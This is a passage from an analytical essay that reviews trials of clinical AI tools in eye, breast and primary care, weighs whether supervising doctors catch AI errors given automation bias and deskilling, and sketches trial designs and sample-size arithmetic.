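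Another 40 patients had no completed grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. That is below the target of 85%, but Abràmoff and colleagues say it would still have met the minimum they had set. The software missed one of the 38 patients whose sight was in danger. The paper also cites earlier studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases.

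The trial measured accuracy and did not follow patients to see who kept their sight. Accuracy and preserved sight are strongly linked for this disease, since the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites evidence that systematic screening prevents 95% of vision loss. But a patient flagged by the software still has to go to the specialist.

A Swedish breast screening trial called MASAI went further, by randomising women and waiting to see who developed cancer. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist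 read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, so a radiologist looked at every image.

The researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings because radiologists missed them or because they grew quickly. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). That is about 82 women with AI and 93 without. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial does not establish the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline. The trial met its aim of showing that AI with one radiologist for most women was not meaningfully worse than two radiologists.

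With AI support, the sensitivity of mammography screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports no increase in false positives. Sensitivity can rise because screening finds more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better test. AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large tumours in the AI group, which is encouraging, but measuring the effect on breast cancer deaths would take much longer.

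### A second opinion in Nairobi

General systems have a harder task because a patient may have any condition. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the patient's record as the clinical officer types. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one gives advice, and a red one opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer who was about to treat a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose for a cold. After a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, she listened to his chest, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

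In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of the clinicians there. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the 108 doctors who rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In its announcement, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), OpenAI wrote that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor".

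These percentages imply that the doctors found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without AI and a treatment error in more than half. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those treated without AI said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. Many of the errors the doctors found evidently made no difference that patients noticed within eight days, probably because most people with minor infections recover whatever the clinician does.

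The Gates Foundation then funded a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who learned something from the tool could apply it to later patients seen without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Callers who didn't know which group patients were in phoned them on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which cases were failures.

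The table gives odds ratios, where a figure below 1 means that the outcome was less common with AI.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or admission to hospital | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
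| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

The notes clearly improved, but no measure of patients' health clearly did. WEMU describes the first row as a 23% fall in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Even that may overstate the benefit, because the raw count was higher with AI, with failures in 102 patients (2.2%) compared with 94 (2.0%) without it. The 23% figure is adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. This matters because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. The adjustment is appropriate, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment needs a larger trial to confirm it.

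Agweyu and colleagues planned for the failure rate to fall from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. They estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

They also write that AI assistance "was safe", but they caution in their discussion that finding no difference does not prove equal safety. Six patients died during the trial and 27 were admitted to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. With so few events, the results are compatible with anything from 70% fewer deaths and admissions to almost twice as many. The panel checked 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts and rated 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

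The tool did save money. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents.

### Judges who had examined the patient

The notes improved, but good notes do not reliably mean good care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this link at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with funding from the Gates Foundation and the World Bank. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, but its design is unusually informative.

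A community health worker interviewed each patient and wrote a plan. An LLM commented on it, and the health worker wrote a second version. A doctor at the clinic then saw the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so the AI's advice never affected anybody's care. The doctor then compared the two versions without knowing which one the AI had influenced. Three academic doctors who had never met the patients also judged some of the notes. The researchers offered patients laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

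Across 660 visits, the health workers changed their diagnosis after 41% of consultations and their prescriptions after 54%. They overwhelmingly said the advice was helpful. The academic doctors preferred the AI-assisted plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the assisted plans were no closer to their own.

The standard was the clinic doctors' own opinion, which could have been wrong, but the laboratory results give some reason to side with the doctors. After seeing the LLM's output, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. They didn't detect significantly more cases of the three conditions, and their treatment matched the test results no better than before.

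This makes the Kenyan notes harder to interpret, because the doctors who rated them had not met the patients either. A reviewer can check whether a plan follows from the record, but can't notice a swollen leg that nobody wrote down. LLMs may be especially good at producing a record that looks complete. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the Kenyan visits, and by its ratings there were 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% fewer by the doctors' ratings.

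### Chatbots that talk to patients

After Google's AMIE did well with actors playing patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* tested it with 100 real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. The researchers came from Google and the hospital that runs the practice. Up to five days before an urgent appointment, each patient typed answers to AMIE's questions and received a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A supervising doctor watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress.

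Supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something, including once when AMIE described a past operation as a future one. By the rule of three, 100 conversations without a stop show only that the rate of stops is probably below 3%. These patients were also unlikely to have an emergency, because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who only had a phone to type on.

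AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who went on to their appointments, and ranked it first for 56%. Blinded reviewers judged its plans to be as appropriate and safe as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. The comparison is hard to interpret because the doctors could examine the patients and AMIE could not, and because most of the doctors who answered a survey had been able to read AMIE's conversation, including its suggested diagnoses, before the appointment. In 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may sometimes have got credit for a diagnosis it had suggested to the doctor. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether anyone got better care.

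*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. The chatbot, PreA, questioned patients for about three and a half minutes before they saw a specialist, then wrote the specialist a report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. Patients found it easier to communicate, and specialists rated the coordination of care at 3.7 out of 5 instead of 1.7.

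The last of these results is less impressive than it sounds, because the report in the comparison group contained only the patient's age and sex, and any decent summary would have beaten that. The trial's main outcomes also did not include patients' health. A shorter consultation means less waiting for other patients, but if it causes the specialist to miss a tumour, the patient is worse off and may still report being satisfied that day. Tao and colleagues found no systematic difference between the specialists' notes with and without PreA. They take this as evidence that the specialists weren't just copying the chatbot, which is reassuring, but it also gives no sign that the specialists' decisions improved.

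### Where performance is lost

A written case already contains the facts, usually because they turned out to matter, but in a clinic someone first has to obtain them. AI Consult could warn about the baby's heart only because his heart rate was in the record. Penda therefore made missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but requiring every observation that might matter would make a system unusable. Early versions of AI Consult prompted for so much missing history that Penda had to relax the rules.

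Patients also leave things out, or save them for later. Two people in the AMIE study had booked appointments for one problem but wanted to discuss another, which was related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. Both told the chatbot, which counts in its favor. A system working from the appointment record would have started with the wrong complaint.

But missing information was only part of the problem in Nigeria. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the symptoms that the clinic doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Its original advice had been about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's choices as towards them.

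Advice has to arrive at the right time as well. Penda first planned to run its check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its responses slowed so much that engineers had to rebuild part of it. Penda wanted answers within seconds, so it preferred a fast model to one that reasons for longer. A busy clinic may therefore not use the models with the best test scores.

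Even timely advice may have no effect. During the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda responded by coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* reports that two patients who died during the study might have survived if clinicians had followed the AI's alerts, and that in one case the clinician had ignored several. In the later trial, clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the red-alert advice that the panel reviewed and partly followed another 57.3%. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were justified only 28.4% of the time. The Nigerian health workers took about a third of the LLM's suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the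 good ones.

Distribution shift, where real patients and clinics differ from the training data or test cases, adds to these losses. Agweyu and colleagues note that LLMs learn mostly from medicine in rich countries, so they may misjudge which diseases are common elsewhere and which tests are available. Penda had to stop AI Consult from recommending tests that its clinics didn't offer. Microsoft's test cases were also all hard to diagnose, whereas 60% of patients in the Kenyan trial had a fever or an infection and about 98% avoided treatment failure. Even a system that was just as accurate for these patients might do them little good, since few needed a better diagnosis than they would have got anyway.

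GPT-4o is now an old model, and the Kenyan researchers say their result is specific to one version. Newer models probably reason better about what is in the record, but they still can't use a sign that nobody recorded. Letting the system act alone would stop clinicians from ignoring its good advice, but it would also stop them from rejecting its bad advice, which in the Kenyan sample was about one red alert in 24.

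### Which measures count

Most of these studies used surrogate measures in place of outcomes patients care about, such as staying alive and being able to look after themselves.

| Measure | Where researchers used it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' ratings of notes | Kenya and Nigeria | The record can improve while the care stays the same |
| Consultation time and satisfaction | PreA | A quick, pleasant consultation can miss a serious disease |
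| Diagnostic accuracy | IDx-DR and AMIE | The patient may not get treatment, or may not need it |
| Interval cancers | MASAI | Fewer of them may not mean fewer deaths |
| Death or admission to hospital | Kenya | In a small trial, there may be too few to compare |

A surrogate is useful when other evidence has shown that improving it improves health. Doctors know that finding diabetic eye damage early saves sight, so accuracy is a sensible surrogate for IDx-DR. The evidence that better notes improve health is weak, and the Nigerian results count against that link. Still, it would be unfair to demand survival data for every use of AI. Agweyu and colleagues point out that deaths are so rare in primary care that a trial of a general-purpose tool would need an impractical number of patients. It would be better to run the decisive trial where bad outcomes are common.

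### A trial that could support the claim

None of the trials so far could have shown that a system is clinically superintelligent, even with perfect results. The trials in Kenya, Sweden and China compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it. To support a claim of superintelligence, a trial would have to let the system's own plan determine the patient's treatment and compare the system with the best specialists available.

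Suppose researchers recruit adults who arrive at hospital with a serious undiagnosed illness but are stable enough to wait an hour. The system and a team of specialists would interview each patient separately, in random order, and see the same initial test results. A nurse would carry out any physical examination the system requested. The researchers would choose the specialists for their track records and match them to the type of case, and the specialists could confer. Each side would then submit a plan that it could not change. If the plans agreed, the patient would leave the trial and receive the agreed care. If they differed in a way that might affect the outcome, a computer would pick one side at random to direct the patient's care until discharge.

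Randomising patients is possible here because each side commits itself before seeing the other's plan. Randomising whole hospitals would reduce the risk of staff picking up ideas from the system, but it would require many more patients. People treated in the same place tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient from that place adds less information. The required number rises by the design effect,

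1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies that ρ is about 0.0056. With the same ρ and 1,000 patients per hospital, the design effect would be 6.6.

The staff treating the patient should not know whose plan they are following, so software would put both plans into the same format. Staff would still need the right to refuse an order they thought would kill the patient. Researchers would record every refusal and analyze the patient in the original group, because otherwise the system's most dangerous plans would disappear from its results. If staff refused often, the two groups' treatment would be more alike, any difference would be harder to detect, and the answers that doctors find hardest to believe would not be tested.

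The main outcome would be death or new severe disability within 90 days. Death registers can supply the first, and callers who don't know the patient's group can assess the second. If p₀ is the rate with doctors and p₁ the rate with the system, the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

The constants give a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The rates below are assumptions, and the last column allows for losing track of 5% of patients.

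| Comparison | Doctors' rate | System's rate | Patients needed per group | Patients to randomise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hospital care | 11% | 9% | 3,500 | 7,400 |
| Best specialists | 10% | 9% | 13,500 | 28,400 |
| Best specialists, smaller difference | 10% | 9.5% | 55,300 | 116,000 |

Showing that a system improves on ordinary care would therefore take about a quarter as many patients as showing that it beats the best specialists by one percentage point. Even a one-point improvement over the specialists may be optimistic, since many seriously ill people will die or become disabled regardless of the decisions made about their care.

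If the plans differed for one patient in four, researchers would have to assess about 114,000 patients, slightly more than MASAI enrolled, to find 28,400 to randomise. At half an hour per patient, the assessments would take specialists 57,000 hours, or about 32 working years. Randomising everyone, including patients whose plans agreed, would require about 470,000 patients.

An independent board would check for harm, starting after the first 1,000 patients, as the board for the Kenyan trial did. It would need a stopping rule written in advance. For example, suppose 150 of the first 1,000 patients in the system's group had died or become disabled, compared with 100 of the first 1,000 in the specialists' group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 trials, so the board should stop the trial. Reviewers should also examine every death, and a random sample of patients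 who seemed to do well, to look for omissions that could cause harm after the 90 days. Even if they found no catastrophic error among the 13,500 patients in the system's group, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of such errors at about one in 4,500. A system could therefore beat the best specialists in this trial without showing that it makes at most one serious error per 10,000 patients.

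The developer would have to leave the system unchanged throughout the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues locked IDx-DR before their trial began, but the AMIE researchers switched to a faster, smaller model halfway through theirs because the original had become too slow. MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its results on interval cancers. A 90-day outcome would shorten the wait, but the developer would probably still have replaced the model by the time the results came out.

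## Can a supervising doctor supply the missing assurance?

A hospital that can't wait years for such a trial will usually have a doctor approve each of the system's decisions. American doctors' organisations want doctors to keep this role. The American Medical Association promotes the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist doctors without replacing their judgement (Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes a new framework from the association that keeps doctors central to patient care.

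Supervision makes care safer only if doctors notice enough of the system's mistakes and leave its correct answers alone. Researchers have tested whether they do, mostly with written cases.

### Doctors with AI, doctors without it, and AI alone

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six diagnostic cases. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and UpToDate. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

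The trial didn't test why the doctors using GPT-4 scored so much lower than GPT-4 alone, so it doesn't show that they ignored good advice. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting was part of the reason. They had refined their own prompt carefully, while only eight of the 50 doctors used such tools every week. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because it rewarded writing out the findings for and against three diagnoses, which an LLM will do more fully than a tired doctor. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with GPT-4 had about twice the odds of being at least partly right as those without it, although this could have been chance. GPT-4's own score of 92% came from three runs on only six cases, so its lead over the doctors without it could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

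A second trial by the same group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 doctors five cases about what to do next for a patient. GPT-4 helped this time. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, doctors who used it scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Everett and colleagues then built a version of GPT-4 to collaborate with doctors, described in *From Tool to Teammate*. Doctors did better with it than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after giving their own. But according to *AI Consilium*, neither trial showed that doctors using the model were better than the model alone.

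The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person worsened its results by 0.54.

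Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted only 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a doctor's review works best for systems that are worse than doctors, but a clinical superintelligence is by definition better than the best doctors.

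These are averages over very different tasks, and the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most research on LLMs. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found tentative signs that human–AI combinations did better when people learned afterwards whether they had been right. This is encouraging, but feedback in medicine can be slow, and a doctor who overrules a correct cancer diagnosis may not find out for a year.

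A separate analysis of 52 healthcare studies is slightly more favorable to doctors. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, and that some teams, though fewer than half, beat both the clinician and the AI working alone.

### When review helps

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *r* the share of its correct answers that the doctor replaces with wrong ones. The accuracy after review is

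a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c.

Review beats the AI alone only if the doctor corrects more errors than he or she introduces. That means (1 − a)c must be greater than ar, or

r < c(1 − a)/a.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the doctor fixes 40% of its errors but overrules 5% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the doctor fixes 40 of the 100 errors and overrules 45 of the 900 correct answers, so accuracy falls to 89.5%. The table shows how the same doctor would change the accuracy of better and worse systems.

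| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy after review | Share of correct answers the doctor could overrule before review did harm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.5% | 17% |
| 80% | 84.0% | 10% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 4.4% |
| 99% | 94.5% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 0.04% |

This doctor improves any system that is right less than about 89% of the time and makes more accurate systems worse. In practice, doctors who learn that a system is nearly always right will probably overrule it less often but also check it less carefully, so *c* is likely to fall along with *r*.

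Figures from a recent study can replace these assumptions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the doctor saw an AI system's answer with extracts from its sources, and could then change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the counts in the paper imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. To match the AI's accuracy, they could have got only 31 of those 644 wrong, or just under 5%, but they got over 10% wrong.

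The doctors in this study had no patient to examine and were told not to look anything up, so they might do better in a clinic. The formula also counts every error equally, but a doctor might miss trivial mistakes and catch the deadly ones. If each error the doctor fixed were ten times as harmful as each error the doctor introduced, the limit for a system that is right 99% of the time would rise from 0.4% to 4%. This is probably the best argument for reviewing a very accurate system, but it depends on doctors being good at spotting dangerous errors in particular, including omissions like those in NOHARM.

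Review also does little to prove that serious errors are rare. Suppose a system makes a serious error in one case in 1,000 and a hospital will tolerate one in 10,000. A doctor who catches 40% of the errors cuts the rate to six in 10,000. If the same doctor also replaces one good answer in 1,000 with a seriously wrong one, the rate rises to 16 in 10,000, compared with 10 in 10,000 for the system alone. The hospital would also have to test the system and its reviewers together, so doctors would have to read all 30,000 clean cases that the rule of three requires. At five minutes per case, that would take 2,500 hours. Other doctors might still catch fewer errors than those who took part in the test.

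### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Half received ChatGPT's normal recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors who received the errors scored 73.3% on average, and the rest scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Looking at the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors did.

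Half the cases had no errors in them, so the loss on the other half was probably about 28 points. Automation bias may not explain all of that loss. The trial had no group without AI, so some doctors who got bad advice might have given the same wrong answers on their own, in which case they lost only the benefit of good advice.

Chanda and colleagues can separate the two, because their doctors answered first. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those the doctor switched to a wrong answer. Doctors gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source shown with the AI's answer supported the wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, many hospitals count on sources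 to help doctors catch mistakes, and here the sources seem to have made some mistakes more persuasive.

Other kinds of explanation have also had disappointing results. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning didn't solve the problem. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

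Having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer may help a little. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first. But the skin doctors had all chosen an answer before seeing the AI's, and about a third of the time they still abandoned a correct answer because of it.

Showing doctors a measure of the AI's reliability has had better results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three LLMs of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others.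 The trial tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so we don't know how much each helped. Three LLMs can also spot an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one that all LLMs tend to make, so in a hospital the light would be green for shared errors.

None of these trials reproduces boredom, the hardest part of supervising a very good system. In the trials with planted errors, half of the cases contained one. If a system makes one serious error in 1,000 cases and a doctor reviews 30 cases a day, the doctor will see a serious error about once every seven weeks. A doctor is unlikely to stay as alert under those conditions as the doctors in a 75-minute experiment.

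### Losing the skill to check

Review also depends on doctors keeping skills that they may rarely use. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared colonoscopies done before the AI was introduced with later ones done without it. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from about 28% to 22%.

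If the AI caused the whole fall, then within months, working with it made these doctors substantially worse at working without it. But the study was observational, and the patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. A fair test would randomise doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then take it away from everyone and compare how well the two groups perform.

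Later work has mostly added reasons to expect deskilling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias undermines competence by discouraging people from reasoning and checking for themselves. Reading an LLM's diagnosis is also a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen, and may fade at a different rate. Even moderate deskilling would matter. If the doctor in the earlier example fixed 20% of the AI's errors instead of 40%, the share of correct answers he or she could safely overrule would fall from 4.4% to 2.2%. Trainees who have always worked with AI may have even less independent skill, because they would never have developed it.

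### The case for removing the doctor

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla took this reasoning to its conclusion in a *JAMA* essay. According to Medical Economics, they argue that LLMs already surpass doctors at gathering information, diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. Citing Vaccaro and colleagues, they say that once AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, a person who tries to correct it will probably make the results worse. Doctors tend to distrust algorithms even when told they are more accurate, and they lose skills as they come to rely on them. In chess, teams of people and computers once beat computers alone, but by 2017 the computers were better without human help. Emanuel and his co-authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical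 workflows by 2030.

Two of the four have a financial interest in this being true. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their argument is still logically sound, and the skin study fits it well. Its weak point is the condition that AI must be consistently better. A chess program can be tested over millions of games, each with an undisputed result, but nobody has comparable evidence about patients.

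Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that in a few recent studies doctors did as well as AI or better, for example on cases with atypical features. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* adds that hospitals spent decades learning that better scores on measurable processes don't necessarily mean better care, and gives the Kenyan trial of AI Consult as an example.

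A second objection is that doctors find out things the model doesn't know. Robert Wachter, a physician who debated Emanuel and Baker-Butler, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it curated facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he doubts that patients know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the problem than when it received the written case. In Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that these laypeople were describing somebody else's illness. One described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", and Emanuel and Baker-Butler think a real sufferer would not do that.

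They also cite a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment before doctors saw them. Although the doctors had access to the AI's recommendations, their own were worse. This is better evidence than another set of written cases, since the AI had to collect its own information. But the doctors may not have read the AI's advice. The Nigerian study also suggests the opposite, since doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no benefit from the AI's advice.

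The Nigerian result is a good reason to keep doctors who examine patients. It is a much weaker reason to have a doctor approve plans from an office, because that doctor has only the record that the system had. A hospital that relied on such approvals could lose most of the value of human involvement and still tell patients that a doctor had checked everything.

The other common argument for a supervising doctor is about responsibility. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, think AI can't accept risk or own the outcome of a treatment decision, however accurate it becomes. They also think a human should weigh each patient's circumstances. A patient deciding whether to risk a dangerous bleed may reasonably want to talk to someone answerable for the advice. But a hospital or a developer can also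 be answerable, and what the law should require is a separate question. Blaming a doctor for an error they had almost no chance of spotting gives the patient someone to sue but doesn't make the error less likely.

### Reviewing only some decisions

A system can need a doctor's approval for some tasks and not for others. It might book a blood test on its own, for example, but need approval to prescribe a blood thinner. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sets out five levels of authority, assigned task by task. At the lowest two, the system only informs or advises. At the third, it prepares an order that takes effect once a doctor has approved it for that patient. At the fourth, it acts alone within fixed limits, and at the fifth, it manages care and adapts as it goes. Liu and Liu don't think more autonomy is always better, and their framework hasn't shown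 that any level is safe.

Sign-off after the consultation belongs at the middle level. The system interviews the patient and drafts a plan, and a doctor later reads both and approves or changes the plan before the patient receives it. The doctor can review many cases in one sitting, and nobody has to watch each conversation live, which supervisors did in Google's AMIE study. But the doctor won't notice that a patient looks grey unless the system has recorded it. The doctor therefore needs an easy way to call or see the patient, and enough time to do so.

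The doctor could instead review only the cases the system is likely to get wrong. Suppose a system is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewing doctor again fixes 40% of errors and overrules 5% of correct answers.

| Cases the doctor reviews | Errors among them | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Errors left in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 49.5 | 55.5 |
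| 100 flagged by the system | 7 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| 20 flagged by the system | 7 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 7.9 |

Review helps here only if more than one in nine of the flagged cases is wrong. With a short list, the doctor also has more time for each case and sees enough real errors to stay alert. But three of the ten errors never reach the doctor, and if those are the fatal ones, the hospital has gained very little. The Swedish breast screening trial was more cautious because a radiologist still read every scan.

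Doctors can also set limits in advance. Hindustan Times describes UpDoc, a tool that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians choose the target and the limits, and the system can withhold advice or send the patient for help. Medical Economics cites a 2023 randomised trial of a voice-based AI for the same job, in which patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This works because insulin dosing has a numerical target and frequent feedback from blood sugar readings, but it is much harder to set limits on a diagnosis.

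Whichever design a hospital chooses, it can test its reviewers by occasionally giving them cases with a known answer, some with a mistake in the plan. A reviewer who fixes 20 of 50 flawed plans has an estimated *c* of 40%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 55%. The hospital also needs to include correct plans, to measure how often the reviewer spoils them. If the system is right 99% of the time, this reviewer does more good than harm only if they spoil fewer than about 0.4% of correct plans. Showing that for one doctor would take about 750 correct plans, with none spoiled.

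## Can existing techniques prevent errors or put a limit on them?

Doctors who review a system's output miss many of its errors, so developers need to prevent errors or at least know how often they occur. Existing techniques can do this for narrow tasks. A calculator can guarantee that the arithmetic for a dose is correct, and a statistical method called conformal prediction can guarantee that a list of diagnoses contains the right one for at least 90% of patients on average, provided new patients resemble earlier ones. But no technique yet guarantees that a diagnosis or treatment is right for a particular patient.

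### Looking up the answer

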